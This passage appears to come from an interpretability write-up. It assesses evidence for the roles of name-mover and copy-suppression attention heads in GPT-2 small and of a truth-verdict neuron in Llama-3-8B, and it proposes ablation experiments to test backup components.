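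Most of the evidence concerns the three name movers as a group. To measure how much each one contributes, researchers would need to remove them one at a time on individual sentences, holding the later backups fixed but letting the outputs of the negative name movers change. They would also need to study head 9.9 on ordinary text, because it scores highly on tests for induction, and copying names may be one instance of a more general role.

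The evidence for the role of head 10.7, copy suppression, is stronger than the evidence for any name mover's role, because McDougall and colleagues tested the head on text similar to the model's whole training data. In the indirect-object task, the head lowers the score of the right answer, "Mary", so it is not a mechanism for choosing "Mary", even though removing it changes that name's score.

Head 10.7 also has its own backup, head 11.10 in the next layer, which suppresses copying too. Once head 10.7 has lowered a word's score, head 11.10 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues therefore expect head 11.10 to do more when head 10.7 is missing. In one experiment, they kept head 10.7's direct effect but hid its output from later components, and the model's predictions became worse. About half of the harm came through head 11.10, presumably because it suppressed words that head 10.7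 had already suppressed.

The role claim survives this, but the claim that GPT-2 small cannot suppress copying without head 10.7 probably does not. Removing heads 10.7 and 11.10 separately and together on the same text would test the second claim. Removing head 10.7 while holding head 11.10 at its saved output would show how much of the suppression head 10.7 does on ordinary runs. The account of the role is still missing part of the signal that directs the head's attention.

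The truth-verdict neuron in Llama-3-8B is neuron 11065 in layer 18. Its weights raise the scores of words such as "true" and "yes" and lower those of words such as "false". The swap experiment shows that it contributes heavily to the verdict in this task but is not the whole mechanism. The right verdict's lead stayed positive on average, so the neuron's effect on how strongly the model favours that verdict is clearer than its effect on which verdict the model gives. The result gives no reason to think that the model needs this neuron to reach the verdict.

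The neuron's role is much less certain than that of head 10.7. Ahmad and colleagues used one question template and measured one answer position, so the neuron might respond to truth, to agreement in general, or to something specific to that kind of question. Tests with other wordings, with "yes" and "no" as answers, and on ordinary text could distinguish these possibilities.

It is also unclear how much the verdict depends on the neuron when other components can't take over its role. Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates based on each one's effect on words related to truth and falsity, so they may have missed a backup that works through other components. Researchers could set the neuron to a dose of 0 and search all later components for any that begin to support the verdict. Holding those components fixed while letting the counterweights respond would give a better estimate of the neuron's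 own contribution to the verdict.
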